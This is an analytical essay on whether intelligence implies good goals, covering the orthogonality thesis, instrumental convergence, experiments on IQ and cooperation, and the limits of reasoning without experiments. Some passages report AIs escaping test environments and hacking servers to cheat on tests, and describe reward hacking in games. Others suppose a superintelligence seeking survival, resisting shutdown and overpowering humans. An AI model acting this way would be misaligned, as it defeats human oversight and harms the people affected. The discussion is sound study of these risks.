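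Pearce's argument may hold for a mind that feels others' pain and can't switch the feeling off. But a machine that feels nothing could predict exactly when people will scream, and it could use that knowledge to hurt them, as a torturer does. Pearce can reply that such a machine isn't full-spectrum. Engineers could still build it, so his argument is a reason to hope for a full-spectrum superintelligence, but not to expect one.

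### Would it question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they support this by asking how a chess computer could become dangerous. A program that considers only chess moves threatens nobody. To be a threat, it has to look beyond the board and work out that more electricity, or the death of its opponent, would help it win. They compare the narrow program to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the broader one to a general, who has to keep deciding which goals matter now and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why an AI that can widen its view like a general would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth what it would take.

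They list thoughts that a superintelligent player of the board game Go might have. In the usual story, it can realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never seems to realize that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They call the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

Häggström replies that "can realize" is ambiguous. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether some things matter more than Go, but it might conclude that they don't. Intelligence also helps an agent reject false ideas, such as the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "more useful for winning at Go", a superintelligence will recognize that nothing is more important than winning at Go.

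This reply is too quick, because Müller and Cannon presumably mean important in an objective sense, which brings back the dispute over moral realism. Häggström has a better reply, which is to restate the moral thoughts as facts that don't depend on anyone's goal, for example that killing all humans would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine can think this and accept it as true but have no motive to act on it, because it wants to win at Go and doesn't care about that balance.

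That answers the charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A broad enough skill at working out how to achieve things lets an agent escape human control, and the same skill lets it think about its goal and keep it. Müller and Cannon are right that humans revise their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we aren't sure what our goals are, whereas a paperclip maximizer would know its goal.

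Häggström was less successful with a question from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier" all along. By that rule, no change of goal could count against his theory, and he later admitted that the answer was partly circular.

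This dispute matters less in practice than the title *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* might suggest, because Müller and Cannon agree that a highly capable AI without general intelligence could do great damage, and possibly cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

### Aaronson's "pretty large angle"

Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips. In 2023 he proposed replacing the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which says that intelligence and goals can be separated, but that this usually takes some effort. He wrote that there are brilliant, well-read people who now mostly care about heroin, but that something normally had to separate their intelligence from their goals.

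We can put numbers on Aaronson's joke, because the correlation between two traits equals the cosine of the angle between them when we draw each as an arrow. The correlation is zero at 90 degrees and 0.17 at 80 degrees. Suppose that intelligence and goodness both follow a bell curve, and consider people who are cleverer than all but one in a thousand. At 90 degrees, half of them would be less good than the average person, compared with about 29 percent at 80 degrees and about 4 percent at 60 degrees. Whether Aaronson's view is reassuring therefore depends heavily on the angle, which he didn't name. The calculation also assumes that all the agents come from one population, and a superintelligence wouldn't come from the human one.

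His main argument, besides the one about the Second World War, is that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, for example by widening their empathy and helping to end slavery. If intelligence and goals were independent in practice, he argues, we couldn't regard education as a means of moral improvement. But education does much more than make people more intelligent. It brings them into contact with strangers, teaches them history and rewards them for behaving well, and it starts with children who already have some capacity for sympathy. It could therefore improve people's goals even if greater reasoning power alone did not.

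He also doubted that powerful AIs would pursue a single goal, since neither people nor chatbots seem to. The argument that an agent will protect its goal is weaker when the agent has many goals. In the same post he estimated a chance of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

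He has since become much more worried. In 2025 he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He now wanted governments to be more cautious, though he was still less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares were. He said he didn't know whether an AI's goals were independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In a comment under the post he called himself sceptical of strong forms of the thesis, and he was about to debate Soares on it.

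By September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization and that he himself had been wrong. His reason was the rapid progress of AI, which had solved famous mathematical problems, and he offered no new argument about goals. A month earlier he had noted that AIs were breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers to steal data, though so far they were doing it to cheat on tests and not "for any strange goals of their own devising".

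Those break-ins are less reassuring than that remark suggests. A system that hacks a server to raise its test score is using a lot of skill to pursue a trivial goal, which the orthogonality thesis allows. But Aaronson is right that the goal wasn't arbitrary, because people had set the test.

### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises Armstrong for spending much of his paper refuting the extreme view that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Someone who thinks, more moderately, that most such superintelligences would turn out well can accept everything Armstrong proves.

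To show that a dangerous superintelligence is likely and not just possible, Fox argued in his talk that humans could survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals would be incompatible with our survival. Lincoln Cannon, otherwise a critic, found this the most interesting part. But counting possibilities gives a probability only if something picks among them at random. Most arrangements of metal parts wouldn't fly, but most aeroplanes do because engineers choose the arrangement and test it. Fox's argument shows that designers have to choose a superintelligence's goals carefully, but not how likely they are to succeed.

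Optimists think designers will give a superintelligence good enough goals. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that AI being "not automatically nice" is a "flimsy reason to worry", because no species is automatically nice, including our own. But humans who aren't nice usually live among others about as strong as they are, and a superintelligence might not. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar counts unfriendly superintelligence among the unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve. He may be right, but this is a forecast about research, and we might not be able to correct a mistake.

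Dung offers some evidence on the other side from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system gets a numerical reward for certain results and learns to get more of it. Engineers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, as long as it isn't too rare for them to learn from. When the reward doesn't match what the engineers wanted, the systems often pursue it very skilfully anyway. In video games, for instance, some have learned to go round in circles forever because it earned points. In these systems, skill and goal vary independently. Dung leaves open whether engineers could also train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with almost any reward. If they couldn't, those abilities would put some limits on its goals.

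In 2012, Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi than one with humanlike values. That seemed natural when people expected programmers to write down an AI's goal. Today's leading models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up human ideas about kindness without anyone defining it. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the models also come to care about it.

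Uncertainty about moral philosophy lowers the risk without removing it. Häggström puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the Moral Realism Tall Order has a one-in-four chance of being true, and that the risk would be zero if it were true and 10 percent if it were false. The overall risk would then be 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 percent. Someone could ignore the danger on these grounds only if she were almost certain of three contested philosophical claims and also certain that the true morality favours human survival.

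### Would it want to dominate?

In a 2015 essay for *Edge*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who expect a superintelligence to want power for its own sake are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. Some humans like to dominate others because humans evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. But intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, he argued, and it doesn't require that particular end. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Scientific American* in 2019. Evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, and social animals a drive for status, but engineers don't have to give either to a machine. LeCun has often remarked that the people who most want to be in charge aren't usually the most intelligent.

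Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a wish to rule, and Bostrom agrees. He thinks that even an alien might have motives like ours, such as concern for its status or loyalty to its group, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about such things at all. Pinker and LeCun in effect defend half of the orthogonality thesis. The other half, that intelligence doesn't by itself bring compassion, is less welcome to optimists. Compassion also evolved, and engineers could leave it out just as easily.

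Those who fear conflict mostly appeal to instrumental convergence rather than assuming that a superintelligence would wish to dominate. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

An AI with a modest goal can still use a lot of resources. Bostrom describes an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it recounts them, then builds better equipment to count them again. Each check reduces the chance of error by less than the one before. But if further checks use up nothing the AI values, and there is nothing it would rather do, it has no reason to stop.

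An agent like this could ruin us without hostility or any wish to rule us, just as a farmer destroys the nests of mice when he ploughs a field. It might trade with us for a while, but Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once when taking what we have became the better option.

In an online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019, LeCun answered this argument by saying that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that disaster is inevitable, but in making it LeCun concedes that the safeguards are necessary. The reply no longer relies on machines lacking a lust for power, which was the original reason not to worry.

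Instrumental convergence has limits too. Bostrom claims only that many agents would seek means such as survival and resources in many situations. An agent whose goal concerns only this afternoon has little use for a longer life. If resources are hard to obtain or use, an agent may do better to work with what it has. Rivals of similar strength also complicate an agent's choices, in ways that Bostrom says we don't yet fully understand. Other reasons, such as a final goal of leaving people alone, can outweigh an agent's reason to want more resources.

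Pinker and LeCun's argument also has a weakness that matters more now than when they made it. Natural selection didn't shape today's language models directly, but it shaped the people whose writing they learn from. In 2012 Bostrom thought a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motives. A language model isn't a copy of a brain, but it learns to imitate text that contains much ambition, rivalry and revenge, as well as much kindness.

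## Intelligence, cooperation and crime measured in people since 2008

Peter Railton suggests that people develop intelligence and moral sensitivity together. This is a claim about how minds learn, so measurements of people are relevant to it. Economists have compared intelligence test scores with how often people cooperate when money is at stake, and criminologists have compared the scores with criminal convictions.

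Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, collected other researchers' experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemma games, played at many universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared the cooperation rate in each with the school's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every extra 100 points in their school's average.

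The study's main weakness is that Jones didn't have the players' own scores. Schools with high averages may also have richer students, who care less about losing a few dollars, or smaller campuses, where players expect to meet again. Either could raise cooperation even if the cleverest students at each school cooperated no more than their classmates. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos called this evidence "very indirect" in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

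Studies that tested the players themselves had mixed results. *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) reviews several. In a 150-round game from 1974, the correlation between a pair's average test score and how often both cooperated was 0.1, which could easily be chance. Among twins who played 100 rounds against each other, it was 0.31. A ten-round experiment from 2009 found no link between a player's own test score and cooperation.

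Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors then ran a ten-round game with students at George Mason University. In each round, both players earned $1 if they both cooperated and 25 cents if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $1.50 and the other earned nothing. The players knew that the game would end after ten rounds, so two selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last round would have defected throughout. Pairs with higher average test scores strayed further from that prediction by cooperating more, and they earned somewhat more as a result.

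### Sorting players by test score

The most informative experiments are those in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016). Students at the University of Warwick took a Raven test, in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern. Two days later they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the higher scorers in one session and the lower scorers in another. The economists didn't tell the students how the groups had been formed. When they later asked roughly a hundred players to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

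The payoffs were in units worth a fraction of a penny, with the player's own payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another (δ = 0.75), so a game lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, each player started a new one with a random, anonymous partner from the same session. Play continued this way for about 45 minutes.

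Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. The high scorers then cooperated more and more, reaching 80 to 90 percent of rounds, while the low scorers stayed at about 40 percent. In the smaller 2014 version, with 130 students, the high scorers earned 4,675 units on average and the low scorers 2,774. Much of this gap arose because the high scorers played faster and completed more rounds (116 against 83), but they also earned more per round (38.5 units against 33.3).

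The two groups' similar start suggests that the high scorers weren't kinder to begin with. After the game, Proto and colleagues asked players whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly, so they provide no evidence that the high scorers were more benevolent, though people may not know or admit their own motives.

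The groups differed most after rounds in which both players had cooperated. Low scorers were then more likely to defect, which earned them 50 units instead of 48 but risked reducing both players to 25 per round for the rest of the game. The economists compare this to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. High scorers were no more lenient toward defectors and, if anything, retaliated more often.

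Results from another game, the stag hunt, support this explanation. In that game, a player who abandons a cooperating partner loses money at once, so there is no short-term temptation to do it. High and low scorers cooperated equally well. Low scorers could therefore cooperate, but they had more trouble continuing when breaking the arrangement brought a small immediate gain.

### When the games were shorter

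Proto and his co-authors then lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent and left the payoffs unchanged. A game now lasted two rounds on average, and the high scorers' advantage disappeared. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers, where it rose. The economists set that session aside as an anomaly. Excluding one of the four high-scoring sessions after seeing its result weakens the finding, but cooperation fell or stayed roughly level in the other three.

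The 2014 version had 60 students in these shorter games, and there the high scorers cooperated even less than the low scorers. In sessions where nobody knew their scores, the figures were 12 and 16 percent. One reason may be that some low scorers went on cooperating for a long time with partners who kept defecting. (The economists had to stop one low-scoring session early, because a player shouted to the room that they should cooperate.)

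It is tempting to say simply that the clever players cooperated when it paid and stopped when it didn't. But with these payoffs the threshold for δ is only 0.08, compared with 0.5 for the payoffs used earlier, so two selfish players could have kept up cooperation in the shorter games too. Their difficulty was that they didn't know what kind of partner they had. Suppose every player either always defects or cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good. A player can expect these totals per game:

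| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.75: player cooperates until betrayed** | 192 | 87 |
| **δ = 0.75: player always defects** | 125 | 100 |
| **δ = 0.5: player cooperates until betrayed** | 96 | 37 |
| **δ = 0.5: player always defects** | 75 | 50 |

In the longer games, a player who tries to cooperate loses 13 units if the partner is a defector and gains 67 otherwise, so trying is worthwhile if at least 16 percent of partners are willing to cooperate. In the shorter games the possible loss is still 13 but the gain is only 21, so at least 38 percent must be willing. The economists estimated that by the end of the sessions with shorter games, high scorers earned about as much by defecting as by cooperating conditionally.

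Their behaviour fits the idea that intelligence makes people respond better to incentives, not that intelligent people simply like to cooperate. If they had all cooperated in the shorter games, they would have earned 96 units per game instead of about 50, but no player, however intelligent, could bring that about alone.

### The short-lived effect of agreeableness

In other sessions, Proto and his co-authors grouped students by personality traits instead of intelligence. One was agreeableness, which covers altruism, trust and willingness to cooperate. In the first round, cooperation was about 10 percentage points higher in the agreeable groups than in the disagreeable ones. By the end the gap was small, because the disagreeable players had learned to cooperate.

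Conscientious groups cooperated less than careless ones from the first round. The economists traced this to cautiousness, one part of conscientiousness, since a cautious player avoids the risk of cooperating with someone who defects.

These results don't mean that kindness is unimportant, but it should show more clearly in games where cooperation brings no later reward.

### One round and no second meeting

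Stephen Burks and colleagues ran such a game with trainee truck drivers in 2009, and Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors describe it in their review. Two players start with $5 each, and the experimenter doubles any money one sends to the other. The first player sends all $5 or nothing, and the second can then send back up to $5. If both send $5, each finishes with $10. If only the first player sends money, the second finishes with $15 and the first with nothing.

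Drivers with higher Raven scores sent money more often when they went first. This could be a selfish bet, because it pays if the other player is likely to return more than $2.50. When they went second, they returned more than low scorers did if their partner had trusted them, even though keeping the money would have left them better off. They also returned less than low scorers did if their partner hadn't trusted them, which looks more like a sense of fairness than general concern for others.

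A similar experiment with people aged 9 to 25 found a weak link between higher Raven scores and returning more money, with a correlation of 0.17. In another, with students at the University of Minnesota, higher scorers returned slightly less, but this could have been due to chance.

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had 446 residents of Tokyo suburbs play several games for money in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2014). Thirty-one of them kept everything whenever they could, and these people had high IQs and tended to think before deciding. Another 39 were almost as selfish but seemed to act on impulse. So in a game without consequences, careful thought may lead some people to conclude that nothing stops them from taking the money. Thirty-one people are too few to show how intelligent people usually behave, but they are clear examples of people who are both intelligent and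 selfish.

### Playing with people who score lower

In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos repeated the longer games with 214 people in Heidelberg and put about half of them in groups that mixed higher and lower scorers. The lower scorers, whose IQs ranged from 76 to 106, learned to cooperate faster in mixed groups than among themselves, and they earned more. The higher scorers, with IQs from 102 to 127, cooperated a little less in mixed groups than among themselves and earned less, at least in the first half of the session.

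The high scorers also became harsher. After a partner had defected alone, they were less likely to return to cooperating than they were in groups of their own kind. The economists attribute this to mistakes, estimating that players departed from their own strategies in 2 to 10 percent of decisions on average. If both players in a pair make mistakes 2 percent of the time, they have about an 85 percent chance of getting through four rounds without one. If they make mistakes 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to 43 percent. A player who meets many error-prone partners gains less from forgiving them, so a harsh strategy becomes more attractive.

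Those players didn't know their partners' scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of knowing them. In the study, 100 students in Germany played the same prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75. In half the sessions, the screen showed each player her own score and a narrow range containing her partner's.

Players who could see that they had the higher score were about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the opening round. The bigger the gap in scores, the less they cooperated. As a result, their lower-scoring partners lost about 2.3 units in that round, while the higher scorers did not gain significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the higher scorers didn't trust their partners to see why cooperation was worthwhile.

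In a second game, the two players had to agree on one of two outcomes or both got nothing. One outcome gave 48 units to the first player and 25 to the second, and the other reversed these amounts. The fair solution is to take turns. Players who knew they had the higher score insisted on their preferred outcome more often, but they didn't get it more often, because the pairs agreed less. When the economists cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12, which gave the lower scorers more reason to resist, the higher scorers became more willing to concede.

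Of the experiments with people, this one most resembles a mind dealing with others it knows are less intelligent, though only loosely, since the participants were students who differed by some points on a pattern test and played for a few euros. But they had good reason to cooperate and often didn't, because they doubted their partner's competence. An agent can therefore be a worse partner to less intelligent people even when it isn't hostile to them and can't overpower them.

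### Convictions and confessions

Laboratory games involve small sums, and the players know that researchers are watching. Criminal records cover more serious behaviour. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015), Joseph Schwartz and colleagues studied Finnish men born in 1987. The army had tested the men's verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning during military service, and official records showed their offences between 15 and 21.

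The army graded the 21,513 men in the sample on a scale from 1 to 9. By the age of 21, men in the bottom three grades were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as those in the top three, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015). The pattern was similar for every type of offence and every kind of reasoning. Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, but it levelled off near the top and may even have increased slightly there. The men with the lowest scores often offended a little less than those just above them.

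Clever offenders may be better at avoiding conviction. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, accepts that there is some evidence for this but thinks it explains only part of the pattern. If it explained the whole pattern, both groups would contain equally many offenders. If courts eventually convicted half of the low-scoring offenders, they would then have to convict only about 14 percent of the high-scoring ones to produce the same ratio. A gap that large seems unlikely for assaults and burglaries by teenagers, but it is easier to believe for fraud.

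The records have other gaps. They stop at 21, before most people have the chance to embezzle from an employer. A reader of Thompson's post pointed out that men who chose civilian service or were exempt for medical reasons never took the tests. A conviction shows that someone broke a law the state enforced, which isn't the same as lacking concern for others. The officials at Wannsee planned a genocide without risking prosecution in their own courts, and people can go to prison for following their conscience.

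The Finnish grades reveal little about exceptionally intelligent people, because the top grade also includes people who are merely very bright. For his book *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 and 756 others with an average of about 115. He asked them about 72 offences, from trivial ones to murder, and interviewed 44 of them at length. The high-IQ group reported somewhat more offending than the others.

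This may not contradict the Finnish study, because both of Oleson's averages would probably fall within the top three Finnish grades, where the link between scores and crime had begun to level off. Oleson also relied on volunteers, many of whom he found through a society for people with very high scores. People who join such a society may differ from equally clever people who don't, and people who answer a long questionnaire about their crimes may be proud of them. Self-reports include crimes that the police missed, but they depend on honesty and memory. The survey is good evidence that very intelligent people commit many kinds of crime, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they do.

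### Dark traits, ethics professors and zero-sum beliefs

Psychologists have tested the stereotype of the evil genius more directly by studying the "dark triad" of narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), combined several dozen samples to test whether people with these traits are unusually clever, or whether less clever people manipulate others to make up for what they lack. They found support for neither idea. A later meta-analysis by Moritz Michels (2022) also found no overall link, though people who scored high on Machiavellianism or psychopathy were very slightly less intelligent on average.

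These traits are almost uncorrelated with intelligence, which puts them at close to 90 degrees to it in Aaronson's terms. However, most of the studies used questionnaires, and intelligent manipulators may not admit to being manipulative.

Intelligence might matter less than how people use it. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists, who think about morality for a living, with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They looked at matters such as voting, donating blood, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and for some of these they could check what people had actually done. Ethicists held stricter views on several questions, but they did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of them.

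The gap between moral judgement and behaviour is clearest in the answers about meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the other professors. Many people therefore did something they judged wrong, which fits the weaker versions of internalism, in which a stronger desire can override a moral judgement.

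The study compares professors with other professors, so it can't show whether people who think about ethics behave better than people who never do. Some of the ethicists might have behaved worse if they had chosen another subject.

Clear thinking should make mistaken zero-sum beliefs rarer. In *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists* (2010), Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller used a large American survey that included a short vocabulary test. People with higher scores were more likely to share economists' views, and the score predicted this better than education did. Since most economists think trade benefits both sides, this suggests that intelligence weakens one kind of zero-sum belief. However, a vocabulary test is a rough measure of intelligence, and agreeing with economists involves much more than rejecting zero-sum beliefs.

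Experience also shapes these beliefs. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023), Sahil Chinoy and colleagues asked about 20,000 Americans whether one group's gain comes at another's expense, for example between countries that trade or between citizens and immigrants. People whose families had immigrated or moved up in society were less likely to think so, while people whose ancestors had been enslaved were more likely to. Slave owners gained by taking from the people they enslaved, so a zero-sum outlook can be a reasonable lesson from a family's history. It may still mislead people in other situations, and intelligence alone may not remove it.

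### Explanations and other kinds of mind

Patience is one possible reason why more intelligent people might cooperate more in long games and commit fewer recorded crimes. Someone who cares more about next year has more to lose from a broken partnership or a prison sentence. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues measured patience by letting players choose between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later. When they accounted for patience, test scores still predicted how often a pair cooperated, so patience can't be the whole explanation. Patience also doesn't always favour peace, since the strong island's patient ruler invaded when an impatient one would have traded.

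The experiments better support the explanation based on errors. High scorers kept to a profitable arrangement more reliably, and their advantage disappeared in the game without temptation. Something similar may be true of crime. Stewart-Williams suggests that intelligent people have more self-control and are better at weighing later consequences against immediate gains. A machine that made few mistakes would share this advantage, but it would also be better at carrying out any other plan, including one to cheat whenever nobody can see.

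Intelligent people also tend to have more to lose by committing crimes. A student with good prospects risks a career by stealing a car, and can usually get what he wants in easier ways. An artificial agent has no career or freedom to lose unless people arrange something comparable, and the threat of being shut down would deter it only if it wanted to keep running.

The effect of upbringing is harder to separate, because a clever child may have parents who also taught her to be honest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History* describes a study of more than a million Swedish men, in which the sons of men with criminal records had lower test scores on average. The researchers concluded that genes shared by father and son explained this, not the fathers' behaviour. If the same genes affect both test scores and the tendency to offend,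 they may account for part of the link between intelligence and crime. Raising someone's intelligence without changing those genes would then reduce crime less than the Finnish figures suggest.

A machine has no human genes or parents, so the part of the link that comes from them gives us no reason to expect anything of a machine. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, an online post about Jones's study, made the broader point in 2012 that his sample covered only humans and so provided no evidence about minds with different motives. Even the psychopaths in these studies had human bodies and grew up among people who could punish them.

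The effect of incentives is the most likely to carry over to machines, because it depends on the payoffs and not on human feelings. The students in Warwick and Heidelberg had to play dozens of games to learn when cooperation was worthwhile. A machine trained on human writing could already have learned this, as well as a great deal about how to cheat. Experimenters can test how it uses that knowledge with the method Proto and his co-authors used, changing only the chance of another round.

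## What thinking alone can and cannot find out: the debate since 2016

The high scorers in the Warwick experiments earned more partly because they made fewer mistakes. Some people expect that a mind that made hardly any mistakes could do almost anything, because it could work out whatever it needed to know. The best-known version of this idea is in Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. The stars start to flicker, sending one bit per second for a month and a half, and more batches follow at ten-year intervals. From these batches of a few million bits, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions. The senders think so slowly that humans have ages to plan, and eventually the humans trick one of them into mixing vials whose contents grow into tiny machines.

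In the story, the humans represent a superintelligence and the slow aliens represent us. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

He accepted that, in theory, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average. Even so, 20 bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis in a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. But he also noted that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. An extreme case is a message encrypted with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of thought will recover the right one.

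### The need for experiments

Three critics attacked this picture of intelligence in 2016 and 2017. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued in a talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, that intelligent creatures don't arrive fully formed, and that people need years of contact with the world and with each other before they can think well. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He wrote that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading everything published so far and thinking about it. That requires experiments, which can't run faster than the processes in the cells. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that each advance in science tends to make the next one harder, so more scientists with better tools produce steady rather than explosive progress.

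To illustrate Kelly's point about time, suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, three spent thinking and nine spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need nine years. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only a third of them, it would finish in three years. Kelly and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how far good thinking can replace experiments. Experiments also require the kind of tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

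In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the falling-apple example literally. According to Newton, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side on a video don't visibly move together. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) To measure such a force in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a case to keep out draughts.

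An AI that had seen only the video would have no sign that apples attract anything. To infer Newton's law, it would have to suppose that something off-screen is roughly 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view. A constant downward push or a camera inside an accelerating spaceship would explain the video more simply. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory would be even harder to find, since it came from a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and from starlight that bent slightly as it passed the sun. titotal also illustrated the problem with two pictures, of an apple and of grass, that were computer-generated, so the objects in them didn't obey either theory.

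Yudkowsky's claim was somewhat weaker than the one titotal refuted. He said only that the AI would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis. The accelerating spaceship is even a step towards general relativity, because Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed, accelerating box couldn't tell the acceleration from gravity. But an AI can't do much with a long list of possible theories until it knows which one is right, and for that it needs Cavendish's apparatus or a telescope.

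titotal admits that no real AI would have to work from two pictures. An AI trained on the scientific literature starts with Cavendish's results and centuries of astronomical records. Such records can contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. For 56 years, the evidence was available and the right idea was missing. A superintelligence might find many more cases like this in data that people already have, and nobody knows how many there are.

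### Why a better forecaster gains so little from chaos

Some things would remain unpredictable even to an AI with all the existing data and a perfect laboratory. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits prediction, however intelligent the forecaster is. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Simulations of the weather, the standard example, are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

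Heninger (2023) worked through a simpler case, a frictionless pinball table with three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 centimetres. Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the distance between them by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5 on this table.

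The same applies to an error in measuring one ball's position. An error of a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, grows to half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 centimetres after 12. By then the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Error in the first measurement | Bounces with the error still below 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ metres (a tenth of a millimetre) | 2 |
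| 10⁻⁷ metres | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom) | 11 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ metres | 20 |

The measurement in the last row is a million times more precise than the one above it, which adds log(1,000,000)/log(5), or about 8.6 bounces. The difference in the table is nine because the table counts whole bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as an absolute limit on how precisely the ball's position can be known. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less certain its speed becomes. Heninger's limit is probably too strict, because the principle matters less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball, it would allow a precision at least a million times finer than an atom, although heat jostling the ball and the disks would limit precision long before that. Even a superintelligence that somehow reached the quantum limit would lose track of the ball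 after twenty-odd bounces.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predictable. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on a particular day next June may still know how often it rains in June. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even these averages shift unpredictably.

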